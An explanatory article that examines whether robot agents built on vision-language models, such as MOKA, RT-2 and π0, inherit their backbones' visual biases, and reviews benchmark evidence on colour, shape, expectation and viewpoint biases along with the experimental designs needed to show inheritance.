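# Do robots inherit the visual biases of the vision-language models they are built on?

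## How robot agents are built on vision-language models

A general-purpose robot agent takes camera images and a command in ordinary language and moves a robot to carry out the command. Since 2023, many developers have built these agents on a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), called the agent's backbone. A VLM is a neural network that takes images and text, produces text, and gets most of its abilities from training on material from the internet. VLMs have visual biases, meaning that their output shifts with features such as an object's colour or the camera angle even when the task gives no reason for it to shift. Robots built on VLMs show similar differences. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboView-Bias*, a benchmark of simulated robot grasping, that agents did best on strongly coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the agents had inherited their VLMs' preferences.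 Developers connect the VLM to the robot in two quite different ways, and whether the inference holds depends a good deal on which one they use.

### The vision-language model

One example is PaliGemma, an open VLM from Google that serves as the backbone of π0, a much-studied robot model. It has just under 3 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) describes three components. A vision encoder called SigLIP turns the image into a sequence of vectors, 256 of them for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A single linear layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Gemma, then processes the image vectors and the words of the prompt together and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. All the information about the picture reaches the language model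 through the encoder, so later components cannot recover a distinction that the encoder loses.

SigLIP and Gemma were first trained separately, SigLIP on pairs of images and texts and Gemma on text alone. SigLIP's training rewarded the encoder when an image's features matched those of its own caption and not those of another. Beyer and colleagues then joined the two and trained the combined model on a billion examples. The tasks included captioning images in more than 100 languages, transcribing text in images, answering questions about which objects are present and how many, and locating and outlining named objects. Two shorter rounds of training at higher resolution followed.

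Developers commonly freeze the vision encoder in this joint stage, holding its weights fixed while the rest of the model trains, because earlier work had found that joint training can degrade its features. Beyer and colleagues trained the encoder too, because captioning and similar tasks can teach it about spatial relations, which image-text matching typically does not. Two VLMs that start with the same encoder can therefore end up with different visual features before either is used to build a robot agent.

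### Agents that query an unchanged VLM

In a VLM-driven agent, the VLM keeps its existing weights. It supplies plans or target points, and other modules handle the movement. *MOKA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this type built around OpenAI's GPT-4V. The agent has a robot arm at a table and cameras that record colour and depth, and it is given commands such as "put the cube in the box".

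The agent first sends GPT-4V the command and a photograph of the table, along with a standing prompt that sets the format of the reply. GPT-4V replies with a list of subtasks. Here the list has only one, which names the object to hold (the cube), the object to act on (the box) and the motion. The agent passes the two object names to GroundedSAM, a combination of separately trained vision models that finds whatever a piece of text describes and traces its outline. The software then marks and labels several points along the edge of each outline and one at its centre, and lays a 5 by 5 grid over the picture, with tiles named as on a chessboard.

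GPT-4V then gets the marked picture back with a set of multiple-choice questions, which VLMs handle better than requests for exact coordinates. It selects the point where the gripper should hold the cube, the point on the box to aim for, and the tiles the motion should pass through before and after that point. It also gives a height for the points in free space and an orientation for the cube.

The VLM plays no part in the remaining steps. The robot uses the depth image to convert each chosen point on an object into a 3D position. A good grip depends on contact physics, which VLMs have learned little about, so a conventional geometric program proposes grips based on the shape of the surface, and the robot uses the one nearest to the VLM's point. The arm then picks up the cube and follows a path through the remaining points.

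The VLM's output is text, so researchers can read it. This let Liu and colleagues sort MOKA's failures into reasoning errors, such as taking a broom by the wrong end because the VLM had confused the part to hold with the part to sweep with, and execution errors, such as a cable slipping through the gripper. The VLM can also be replaced. *RoboView-Bias* tested MOKA with two different VLMs, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o. However, GroundedSAM also learned from images and may have biases of its own, so a bias in MOKA does not necessarily come from its VLM.

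### Agents that train the VLM to act

The alternative is to turn the VLM itself into a policy, which chooses a robot's actions from what it observes and is told. Developers make such a policy, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), by training a VLM further on robot demonstrations. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, coined the term. It represents each movement as eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. A VLM can already output numbers as tokens, so it could learn to answer a question about what the robot should do next in the same way as it answers one about a photograph. The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months. According to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, human operators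 steered those robots through more than 130,000 performances of kitchen tasks.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate component for movement. For "put the cube in the box", its input consists of two or three camera images, the command and the current angles of the robot's joints. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, set it out, the PaliGemma backbone processes the images and the words. A second network, the action expert, draws on the backbone's internal features layer by layer. It has 300 million parameters and no pretraining on web data.

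The action expert produces a block of 50 successive actions at once, by a method called flow matching. The block, A, starts as random numbers. The expert computes a direction v from the block and the observation o, the software shifts the block a little in that direction, and the cycle runs ten times:

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

The developers mixed recorded actions with random noise in varying proportions and trained the expert to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. After the tenth step, the block holds usable commands. The robot executes the first 16 or 25, depending on the type of arm, then repeats the calculation with new images. Over many such cycles, the gripper closes on the cube and carries it to the box.

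π0 never outputs the word "cube" or marks a spot on a picture. If it fails to pick up a grey cube but would have picked up a red one, no intermediate output shows whether the backbone failed to identify the object or the action expert failed to reach it. That makes the source of a bias much harder to find than in MOKA. One design choice favours continuity with the original VLM. Black and colleagues let information pass from the images and words to the action expert but not back, to keep the backbone's inputs close to those of its first training.

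VLAs are now the usual approach. Lee reported in September 2026 that the models behind most robots of the current boom follow RT-2's basic architecture. The newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs. It describes π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0, as widely used, though no longer its maker's most advanced model. Anyone can download π0.5's weights. Researchers also work with a growing number of other VLAs. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) cites GR00T N1, X-VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and InternVLA-A1. These citations show that the models matter in research, but not how many robots run on them.

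### Training stages and the backbone's weights

A VLA such as π0 goes through three stages of training, whereas the VLM in MOKA goes through only the first. VLM pretraining, on images and text, produces the backbone. Robot pretraining then exposes the model to a broad mixture of demonstrations. For π0 this came to more than 10,000 hours, mostly the company's own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, with public datasets making up 9.1% of the mixture. Last comes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, here for the task the robot is meant to perform. Black and colleagues used about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. (They call the second stage "pre-training" and the third "post-training", so a "pre-trained" π0 has already had a great deal of robot data.)

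At each robot stage, the developers must decide how much of the backbone to alter. They can update all its weights, or they can freeze it and train only the part that generates actions, in which case the backbone computes exactly the same features as it did in the VLM. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an intermediate option. It keeps the original weights fixed but adds a small trainable correction to each layer, which can still change the network's behaviour. A layer's weight matrix W is replaced by W + BA, and training adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method for language models, reports that it reduces the number of trainable weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

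Developers can also keep the original web data in the training mixture alongside the robot demonstrations. This is called co-training, or co-fine-tuning in Brohan and colleagues' paper, and it was meant to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned as a VLM. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for one version of RT-2 and about two thirds for the other. With 55 billion parameters, the co-trained model succeeded in 63% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 52% for the same model trained further on robot data alone. The gap was smaller at 5 billion parameters, 44% compared with 42%.

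### Why builders want inheritance

Developers use these techniques because they want the robot to keep what the VLM learned. Robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and no collection covers more than a small fraction of the objects and words that appear on the web. Black and colleagues use the word "inherit" for what π0 is supposed to get from its backbone.

In the best-known illustration, a 2023 test of RT-2, researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. They told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, and it did. Lee recounts that Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, said Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the link between her name and her face had to come from the internet.

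Brohan and colleagues ran each of the three celebrity commands only five times per model. The larger RT-2 model succeeded in 53% of these trials, the smaller one in 33%, and RT-1, an earlier robot model without VLM pretraining, in 20%. With three photographs on the counter, a robot that always delivered the can but chose the photograph at random would also score about 33%. The full set of such tests, which also covered symbols, logos, sums and commands in other languages, is stronger evidence for inheritance. Across that set, the two RT-2 models averaged 60% and 40%, and RT-1 averaged 17%.

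RT-1 was a far smaller network, which might explain part of that gap. Brohan and colleagues also compared models of the same size. Their 5-billion-parameter version succeeded in 42% of the trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings when it started from the VLM's weights, but only 9% when they trained it from scratch. Black and colleagues found that π0 followed language commands much better than π0-small, a model without a VLM, but they acknowledge that π0-small was also a much smaller network. π0-small also had a pretrained image encoder, so it was not free of earlier visual training.

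Web data helped RT-2 apply its skills to new objects and new words but gave it no new movements, and it did poorly at wiping with a towel or gripping an object by its handle. If biases transfer in the same way, they should affect which objects a robot picks out and how well it recognises them more than how its arm moves.

The inheritance argument assumes that visual biases could pass from a VLM to a robot in the same way as useful knowledge. The weights that connect a name to a face were not trained to separate that knowledge from an irrelevant preference for red over grey, so a developer who keeps one may well keep the other. In MOKA, the VLM that names the cube has not been retrained for the robot, so nothing prevents its preferences from carrying over. In π0, a preference would have to persist through training on thousands of hours of robot data and then through fine-tuning, and both stages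 can also create preferences that the backbone never had.

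## What it means for a bias to be inherited

A robot agent has a visual bias if a visual feature that should not matter to the task systematically changes what the agent does. For example, if an agent succeeds at putting a block in a box in 70% of trials with red blocks and 40% with grey ones, and only the colour differs between trials, it has a colour bias. The bias is inherited if the agent has it because its backbone had it before any robot training. Showing that the backbone's bias caused the agent's is most of the difficulty, although researchers can also mistake something else for a bias in the first place.

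### What counts as a visual bias

A high bias score can reflect an agent's general weakness rather than bias. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu and colleagues calculate a bias coefficient by dividing the standard deviation of success rates across the values of one visual factor by the mean success rate. A standard deviation of 10 points gives a coefficient of 20% if mean success is 50%, but 100% if mean success is 10%. One of the agents they tested, SimpleAgent, pairs a VLM with a rule-based movement routine. When it ran on GPT-4o, it succeeded in only 1.56% of trials across different camera positions, so its coefficient of 175% mainly reflects its failure at the task. Under small camera rotations it never succeeded, which leaves the coefficient undefined.

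The coefficient also has no direction. An agent that did best on grey and worst on red could score the same as one with the opposite pattern. In *RoboView-Bias*, success often rose and fell sharply between camera positions, and some altered views worked better than the original. A visual preference is a bias with a direction, such as handling red objects better than grey ones. Direction matters for inheritance because two networks can easily both be sensitive to colour for unrelated reasons, but it would be more of a coincidence if both did best on the same colours.

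Some differences in success are justified. A grey block on a grey table is harder for anyone to see, and a command to fetch "the red block" makes colour part of the task. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude unclear scenes by having GPT-4o check whether each picture contained a small solid object and a yellow box, and whether a person could clearly identify both. Human reviewers then went through the scenes, which were adjusted and rechecked until more than 95% passed.

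This shows that people can see the objects, but not that every colour is equally easy to see. GPT-4o was also the VLM in some of the tested agents, so the first check may have removed scenes that would have exposed its weaknesses. A stricter check would give every block the same contrast with the table, or measure how long people take to find each block.

### Choosing an object and handling it well

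A preference can show up in which object an agent picks, or in how well it handles the object it has to use. Psychologists usually measure the first kind. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes a standard test of children in which an experimenter shows an object with a made-up name, then two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The child says which of the two shares the name, and the shape bias is the proportion of children who pick the shape match. A related test for image classifiers uses pictures that combine, for example, the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. "Cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. The experimenters discard any other answer, so the score doesn't measure how often the classifier recognized neither.

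*RoboView-Bias* measures performance. Each scene has one block to move, so the agent does not choose between blocks of different colours. A robot that always picks the red block when given a choice might still pick up a lone grey block just as reliably, so a preference in choosing need not appear as a difference in performance.

An argument for inheritance therefore has to compare the same measure in the VLM and the robot. Liu and colleagues counted the colour words that the VLM in MOKA used to describe the scene, and the four most common were red, blue, green and grey. They suspect that shadows led the VLM to call some blocks grey. Yet the agents did worst on colours such as grey and white, so predicting better performance on the colours the VLM named most often would have been wrong for grey.

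### Inheritance as a difference of gaps

The causal definition is that, with the robot data, the scenes and the training procedure held fixed, the robot's bias changes when the backbone's bias changes. For colour, the robot's bias can be written as a gap G. For a robot built from backbone b with robot data d, this is its success rate S on saturated (strongly coloured) objects minus its success rate on grey ones:

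G(b, d) = S_saturated(b, d) − S_grey(b, d)

Suppose backbone A has a stronger preference for saturated colours than backbone B, and the two are otherwise alike. The effect of that preference on the robot is then the difference between two gaps:

G(A, d) − G(B, d)

If the difference is zero, the extra preference in A did not reach the robot. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) applies the same logic to face classifiers. It measures bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men, and compares it across pretrained models given the same fine-tuning.

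Comparing gaps rather than success rates removes the effect of differences in general skill. If a backbone makes the robot 15 points better on every colour, the gap stays the same. The comparison is most informative when success rates are in the middle of the range, and it stops working near 0% or 100%. A robot that already succeeds in 98% of trials with saturated colours has almost no room to improve on them, and one that always fails has a gap of zero whatever its backbone's bias.

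### The argument for inheritance

Set out in full, the case that a robot has inherited a bias B has four premises:

1. The backbone has B.
2. The robot agent has B.
3. B survived robot training.
4. Nothing else explains why the robot has B.

Liu and colleagues measured (2) and concluded only that the colour bias was "likely inherited". MOKA uses its VLM unchanged, so (3) is automatically true for it. π0 needs separate evidence for (3), because robot training could replace the backbone's preference for red with a new preference that looks the same.

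A VLM and a robot with matching biases can seem more closely connected than they are, so (1) and (2) are not enough. Research on language models shows how misleading such a match can be. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from their online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model associated each occupation with "she" or "he". Afterwards, they measured how much more often it correctly classified biographies that used one pronoun than biographies that used the other. Across 28 occupations, the two biases had a correlation of 0.43.

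They then randomised the pretrained model's weights. Its original associations largely disappeared, but the fine-tuned classifier's biases hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupations with those of the unaltered version. Most of the original match came from the biographies used for fine-tuning, which contained the same cultural patterns as the pretraining text. So (1) and (2) were both true, but inheritance explained little of the result. Pretraining did play some part, however, and balancing the pronouns in the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias from the pretrained model.

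### Rival explanations

If a bias doesn't come from the backbone, its most obvious source is the robot data. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as a statistical dependence, in the training data, between the actions a and visual factors v that are irrelevant to the task. This means that I(a, v) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing v tells one about a. If red blocks in the demonstrations usually stood on the left, a policy could learn to reach left whenever it saw red. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the factors that policies learn to rely on in this way.

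The choice of demonstrations can affect what a policy attends to and what it does. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) compares a policy trained on standard demonstrations with one trained on a different dataset, named β-Data. In one trial, both had to pack a stuffed yak into a large box. The β-Data policy's attention settled on the yak, and the robot packed it. The other policy's attention was diffuse, and the robot packed a bag of chips instead.

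Robot data can also create a bias without any spurious correlation. If every block in the demonstrations is red, colour carries no information about the action, so I(a, v) is zero, but the robot may still do worse on colours it has never handled. This may apply to π0 in *RoboView-Bias*. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 350 scripted demonstrations that varied the block's position, its shape and the wording of the command, but not the block's colour. The benchmark's default colour is red, so the demonstrations probably contained only red blocks. If that were the whole explanation, success should fall as colours become less like red. π0 should then do no better on vivid green than on mid-grey, which is closer to red in RGB coordinates. An advantage for saturated colours of every hue would be harder to explain this way, although similarity within a neural network need not match distance in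 RGB.

Liu and colleagues evaluated agents built on different VLMs and found that all of them had lower success on grey and white blocks. This is consistent with inheritance if the VLMs all share a preference for other colours. But if grey blocks were harder to see in these scenes, that would also lower every agent's success, whatever its VLM.

In a VLM-driven agent such as MOKA, the bias may come from a module other than the VLM. Liu and colleagues replaced the VLM's colour words with the names of similar colours and measured how confidently Grounding DINO, the detector in GroundedSAM, located the object. The replacement clearly raised the detector's confidence in 17.78% of cases. The two models apparently divide up colours differently, so MOKA could fail on a block even when the VLM's description fits its own colour categories. SimpleAgent has no separate detector, so this mismatch cannot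 explain its biases.

The remaining rival explanation is that the preference comes from features common to most image data. Perhaps any network that learns from ordinary photographs handles saturated colours better. The VLM and the robot would then have the same bias, and so would a robot with a different backbone. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) offers some indirect support for this explanation. Across 194 VLMs, the size and curation of the training dataset predicted robustness to spurious correlations more reliably than other design factors did. But that result concerns spurious correlations in general and does not show that image data favours saturated colours.

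In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a criterion for image classifiers that rules out several of these rival explanations at once. The bias must be present in the pretrained model, present after fine-tuning, and absent from a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data alone. If a robot trained from scratch on the same demonstrations showed no colour gap in the same scenes, neither the demonstrations nor the scenes would be enough to produce one.

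It is hard to compare a pretrained robot policy with one trained from scratch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned a range of VLMs into robot policies and found that performance collapsed on two of their three benchmarks when they trained the same kind of policy from scratch. If a policy nearly always fails, its success rates can barely differ between colours, so a lack of bias would not be evidence that the pretrained policy inherited its own. Comparing two pretrained backbones avoids this problem.

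### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has two backbones, A and B, and two sets of demonstrations, one with balanced colours and the other mostly with red objects. It trains all four combinations in the same way, tests them in the same scenes, and finds these gaps between saturated colours and grey, in percentage points:

| | Balanced robot data | Red-heavy robot data |
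|---|---|---|
| Backbone A | 20 | 30 |
| Backbone B | 4 | 14 |

Switching from backbone B to backbone A adds 16 points with either dataset (20 − 4 and 30 − 14). Switching from balanced to red-heavy data adds 10 points with either backbone (30 − 20 and 14 − 4). The remaining 4 points appear even with backbone B and balanced data. They could come from the visibility of the grey objects, or from a weaker preference that B also has. A researcher who had tested only A with red-heavy data would have seen a 30-point gap and might have attributed all of it to the backbone.

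Real results may not add up so neatly. If A with red-heavy data had a gap of 45 points instead of 30, the backbone would contribute 16 points with balanced data and 31 with red-heavy data. The backbone's contribution would then depend on the data, and the laboratory would have to report both figures.

It would also need many trials. Each difference of gaps combines four success rates. With n independent trials for each rate, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 trials and 5 for 400. An effect of 16 points could easily be noise with 100 trials per rate but would be fairly convincing with 400. Success can also vary between training runs with identical settings, so the laboratory would have to train each combination several times.

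### Why swapping backbones is not enough

The 16 points in the example measure inheritance of the colour preference only if A and B differ in nothing else that affects the gap. Two off-the-shelf VLMs differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues gave all their VLMs the same robot data, training settings and image resolution, and a nearly identical action component. But the models still ranged from 1.7 to 31.1 billion parameters, and each needed its own prompt format.

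The resulting robots differed in which objects they picked up reliably. With Qwen2.5VL-7B as the backbone, the robot picked up a carrot in 12.5% of trials and an eggplant in 100%. With PaliGemma-2, it picked up each in 75%. Anyone who used the carrot and eggplant as a test of orange against purple would find a colour gap of 87.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5VL-7B and none for PaliGemma-2, even though the objects also differ in shape and size. Testing identical blocks in different colours removes that problem, but a backbone's colour gap can still depend on its general ability to locate objects.

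*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports similarly uneven results on real robots. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but PaliGemma2 was the only one of three backbones that ever folded a shirt.

Researchers have become more careful about what they hold fixed when they compare backbones. *GroundingPI* (2026) gives every backbone an action module of the same capacity and lets the command and the robot's joint positions reach that module only through the backbone. *RoboSeed* (2026) matches the data, the number of training updates, the optimiser and the choice of frozen modules, among other things. It still has to adapt the connection between backbone and action module to the width of each backbone's internal features, and the same number of updates can require different amounts of computation. These controls make it reasonable to attribute a difference to the backbone as a whole, but not to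 one of its preferences.

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tried to relate robot performance to specific properties of the vision model. They trained simulated robots on the frozen features of 15 vision models, then changed the lighting and textures and added distracting objects. They could measure the tendency to classify by shape in only some of the models. Among these, a stronger tendency went with greater success under the changes for ResNets, an older type of network, but not for vision transformers, the type that includes PaliGemma's encoder. Architecture made a difference even when they held the training data and the number of parameters constant. A preference in the vision model may therefore predict the robot's behaviour in one family of networks but not in another.

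Swapping the VLM can also wrongly suggest that a bias isn't inherited. If all available VLMs prefer saturated colours to a similar degree, the robot's gap will stay about the same whichever one the developers use, even if every robot got its preference from its backbone.

### A more decisive test

A cleaner test uses only one backbone. The experimenters make two copies and train one to prefer saturated colours, for example with tasks in which the correct answer is usually the most colourful object. The other copy gets the same amount of training on the same tasks, but with the colours balanced. The second copy needs this training because any extra training can affect the robot. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs on tasks such as pointing at objects and judging distances before turning them into robot policies, and none of the resulting robots did better than the one built on the original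 VLM.

Before robot training, the experimenters check that the copies differ in colour preference and are about equally good at everything else. They then put both copies through identical robot training and compare the colour gaps. They can also work in the other direction, starting from a VLM with a natural preference and training it out of one copy. That version is closer to the claim about robots, and it works even if every available VLM has the same preference.

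Researchers in neighbouring fields have carried out the separate steps. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used altered pictures to train image classifiers to rely on shape instead of texture, and Salman and colleagues planted biases in image classifiers before fine-tuning them. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) did the opposite, reducing a language model's bias and then fine-tuning it for other tasks without further correction. Steed and colleagues report that this can reduce bias in the later tasks, though their own changes to a pretrained model had little effect.

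A limited search found no published test of this kind on a robot policy. Some experiments have the right structure but measure skill instead of bias. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) changes only the backbone's weights, keeps the later training identical, and attributes gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points in success to the backbone alone.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to the full design. They trained two copies of Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, one with its vision encoder frozen and one with the encoder trained too. They then built robot policies from both copies and from the original. When the encoder was frozen during robot training, the copy with the altered encoder succeeded in 45.7% of trials, compared with 27.6% for the original VLM. When the encoder could change during robot training, the figures were 59.4% and 56.3%, a difference of about three trials in 96. In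 both cases, the copy whose encoder had been frozen during the earlier training on photographs did little or no better than the original.

A colour preference might well be more persistent than this skill. If it behaved the same way, it would mostly disappear once developers let robot training change the encoder. But robot training rewards any feature that helps with control, so the original VLM could learn during that training much of what the altered copy already had. Training on demonstrations that contain only red blocks does not reward improvement on grey ones in the same way.

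## Visual biases measured in vision-language models

Researchers can test premise (1), that the backbone has the bias, without a robot by showing a VLM pictures that differ in one visual feature and comparing its answers. In these tests, VLMs often report what a scene usually contains when the picture contains something else, and most rely somewhat more on an object's shape than on its texture. Colour can also change their answers, but how much and in which direction depends on the model. The evidence is weakest for a general preference for saturated colours, the bias that matters most for the claim about robots.

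### Shape, texture and colour

Researchers have also tested VLMs on cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. Software makes these images by repainting a photograph of one object with the surface patterns of another. Shape bias is the proportion of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 VLMs from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,200 of these images. The VLMs fell between people, who have a shape bias of 96% on this test, and ResNet-50, an image classifier with no language training, which has a shape bias of 22%. They averaged 61.6% when they chose from a list of categories (range 52.9% to 73.8%) and 63.9% when they described the picture in their own words. GPT-4V, the VLM in the original version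 of MOKA, was an outlier with a stronger bias towards texture. It also refused to answer about 10% of the multiple-choice questions.

A VLM with a shape bias of 62% still classifies more than a third of the scored images by texture. A robot that relies on such a model could misidentify objects with misleading surfaces. For example, when told to fetch an orange, it might pick up a cushion with an orange-peel pattern. But shape and texture agree in most household objects, so even a strong texture bias would not change which of these the robot picks.

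These results are about texture, so they don't measure how much weight a VLM gives to colour. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a Gemini model, a Claude model and GPT-4o generalised by shape or colour when learning from examples. In one task, the VLM learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and then had to classify a yellow cube. Answering "dax" meant that it had generalised by shape, and "fep" by colour. In another task, it picked the odd one out from a group in which one object differed from the rest in colour and another in shape.

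The VLMs had a moderate preference for shape overall. In the tasks with made-up names, the preference was stronger when they saw pictures of the examples than when they read descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, Claude's preference for shape was stronger with descriptions. GPT-4o leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the VLMs read descriptions, they also gave more weight to whichever feature came first.

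English puts colour before the noun, as in "the red cube", so word order might lead a robot to rely more on colour than it would from pictures alone. However, Allen and colleagues measured how VLMs form categories, which is a different task from following a command. A preference for shape over colour also does not show whether a VLM handles some colours better than others.

### From the vision encoder to the VLM

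A VLM built on a pretrained vision encoder could inherit the encoder's biases, just as a robot built on a pretrained VLM could inherit the VLM's. Most of the VLMs that Gavrikov and colleagues tested use a frozen CLIP encoder, which, like SigLIP, was trained to match images with text. An encoder bias that doesn't affect the VLM's answers is unlikely to affect a robot that acts on those answers.

Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape biases of 11 VLMs with those of their encoders. An encoder can classify an image without a language model by finding the category name whose features are most similar to the image's. The VLMs' shape biases ranged from 9.5% below their encoder's to 7.4% above it. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the average difference was close to zero.

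That is what we would expect if the VLMs had inherited their shape bias. But all 11 used CLIP or a close relative as their encoder, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the encoder's bias changes. The evidence for inheritance would be stronger if a VLM built on an encoder with a strong texture bias, like ResNet-50's, had also preferred texture.

VLMs also match their encoders less closely on individual images than on average. Gavrikov and colleagues measured how much a VLM and its encoder failed on the same images, and found overlap scores from 51.4% to 78.7%, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is perfect overlap. The language model and the prompt therefore seem to affect which cue decides the answer, even after the encoder has processed the image.

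In three of the VLMs, the researchers could also see the language model's confidence in each option, and nearly all of it was in a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture answers were the top two options in only 17.7% of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on information about both shape and texture, and that the language model then discards one of them.

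The researchers asked explicitly about shape or texture, and had another language model search for more effective prompts. This moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the same images as the final test, so the prompts it found might not work as well on other images. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. Those told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

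A bias in a VLM's answers is weaker evidence about π0 than about MOKA, even before robot training has changed any weights. MOKA acts on the VLM's written answer, so the language model's choice between two cues directly affects what the robot does, and the developers could influence that choice through the standing prompt. π0's action expert uses the backbone's internal features at every layer, where information about both cues may still be present.

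### Expectation and surroundings

VLMs learn from the web that chickens have two legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge interferes with what VLMs report about a picture. The researchers changed one countable detail in images of familiar things. For example, they gave animals an extra leg, added a stripe to a logo, took a piece off a chessboard or added a row to a Go board. Then they asked the VLMs neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

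Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all identified the subjects of the unaltered pictures and counted correctly every time. On the altered pictures, their average counting accuracy was 17.05%. It was 2.50% for mammals with a fifth leg and 1.01% for birds with a third leg.

The VLMs could have answered the questions about the unaltered pictures from memory, so their perfect scores do not prove that they can count. Two further experiments give better evidence that expectation causes the errors, because accuracy was lower when the picture contained more clues to the familiar subject. When Vo and colleagues removed the background around the altered object, accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points. When they wrote the subject's name into the picture, for example "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

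A VLM's expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or lines per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The VLMs often answered as if this cell fitted the pattern too. They could not have memorized the answer from the web, because the researchers invented the grids.

The background effect counts as a visual bias here because the background doesn't affect how many legs an animal has. The evidence for it is some of the clearest for any bias measured in VLMs, with large effects in models from three companies. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Letting the VLMs reason for longer raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but beyond that point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

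A VLM-driven agent could make the same mistake when it plans. If it has to empty a crate that normally holds six bottles but today holds seven, it might plan only six subtasks. The effect would be harder to detect in a VLA because it doesn't output a count. Robot training can also teach a policy to take the usual actions for a scene, even without a bias inherited from the VLM.

### Viewpoint and position

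The robot agents tested in *RoboView-Bias* were sensitive to camera position, but tests on VLMs offer little comparable evidence. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing a related bias, whether a VLM favours one part of the picture.

In *ActionLens*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs about short film clips in which two people do different things, and identified the person in question with either a coloured box or a description such as "leftmost person". All five VLMs in this comparison did worse with the description, by 1.15 to 6.50 percentage points. They had trouble connecting a description to a person, and a robot told to pick up the leftmost cup could have the same trouble. This is a general weakness. It would be a left-right bias only if the VLMs did better with people on one side than on the other.

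Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, gave four VLMs pictures of text and asked whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. In the longer texts, all the positive words were in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL-7B and one version of LLaVA always gave the sentiment of the second half. IDEFICS2-8B gave the sentiment of the first half in 93% of cases, and another version of LLaVA did so in 97%. These preferences may depend on reading order, which the objects on a table don't have, so they are weak evidence that a VLM favours the left or right of a scene.

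A search found no 2026 tests of viewpoint or left-right preferences in ordinary scenes. Premise (1) remains open for both preferences, even if a robot clearly shows them.

### How VLMs name colours

Colour names matter in a VLM-driven agent because the VLM may pass them to another module, as in MOKA, where it names the object for GroundedSAM to find. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six VLMs plain squares in 957 colours and asked what they would call each colour. They repeated the question 100 times per colour because a VLM's answers can vary between attempts.

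The VLMs shared 21 colour terms, which made up 67.7% of all their answers. GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 used these terms in more than 88% of their answers, while Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used them in only about half. Qwen2.5 also distinguished between "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue" across a range of colours that GLM-4.1V called "blue".

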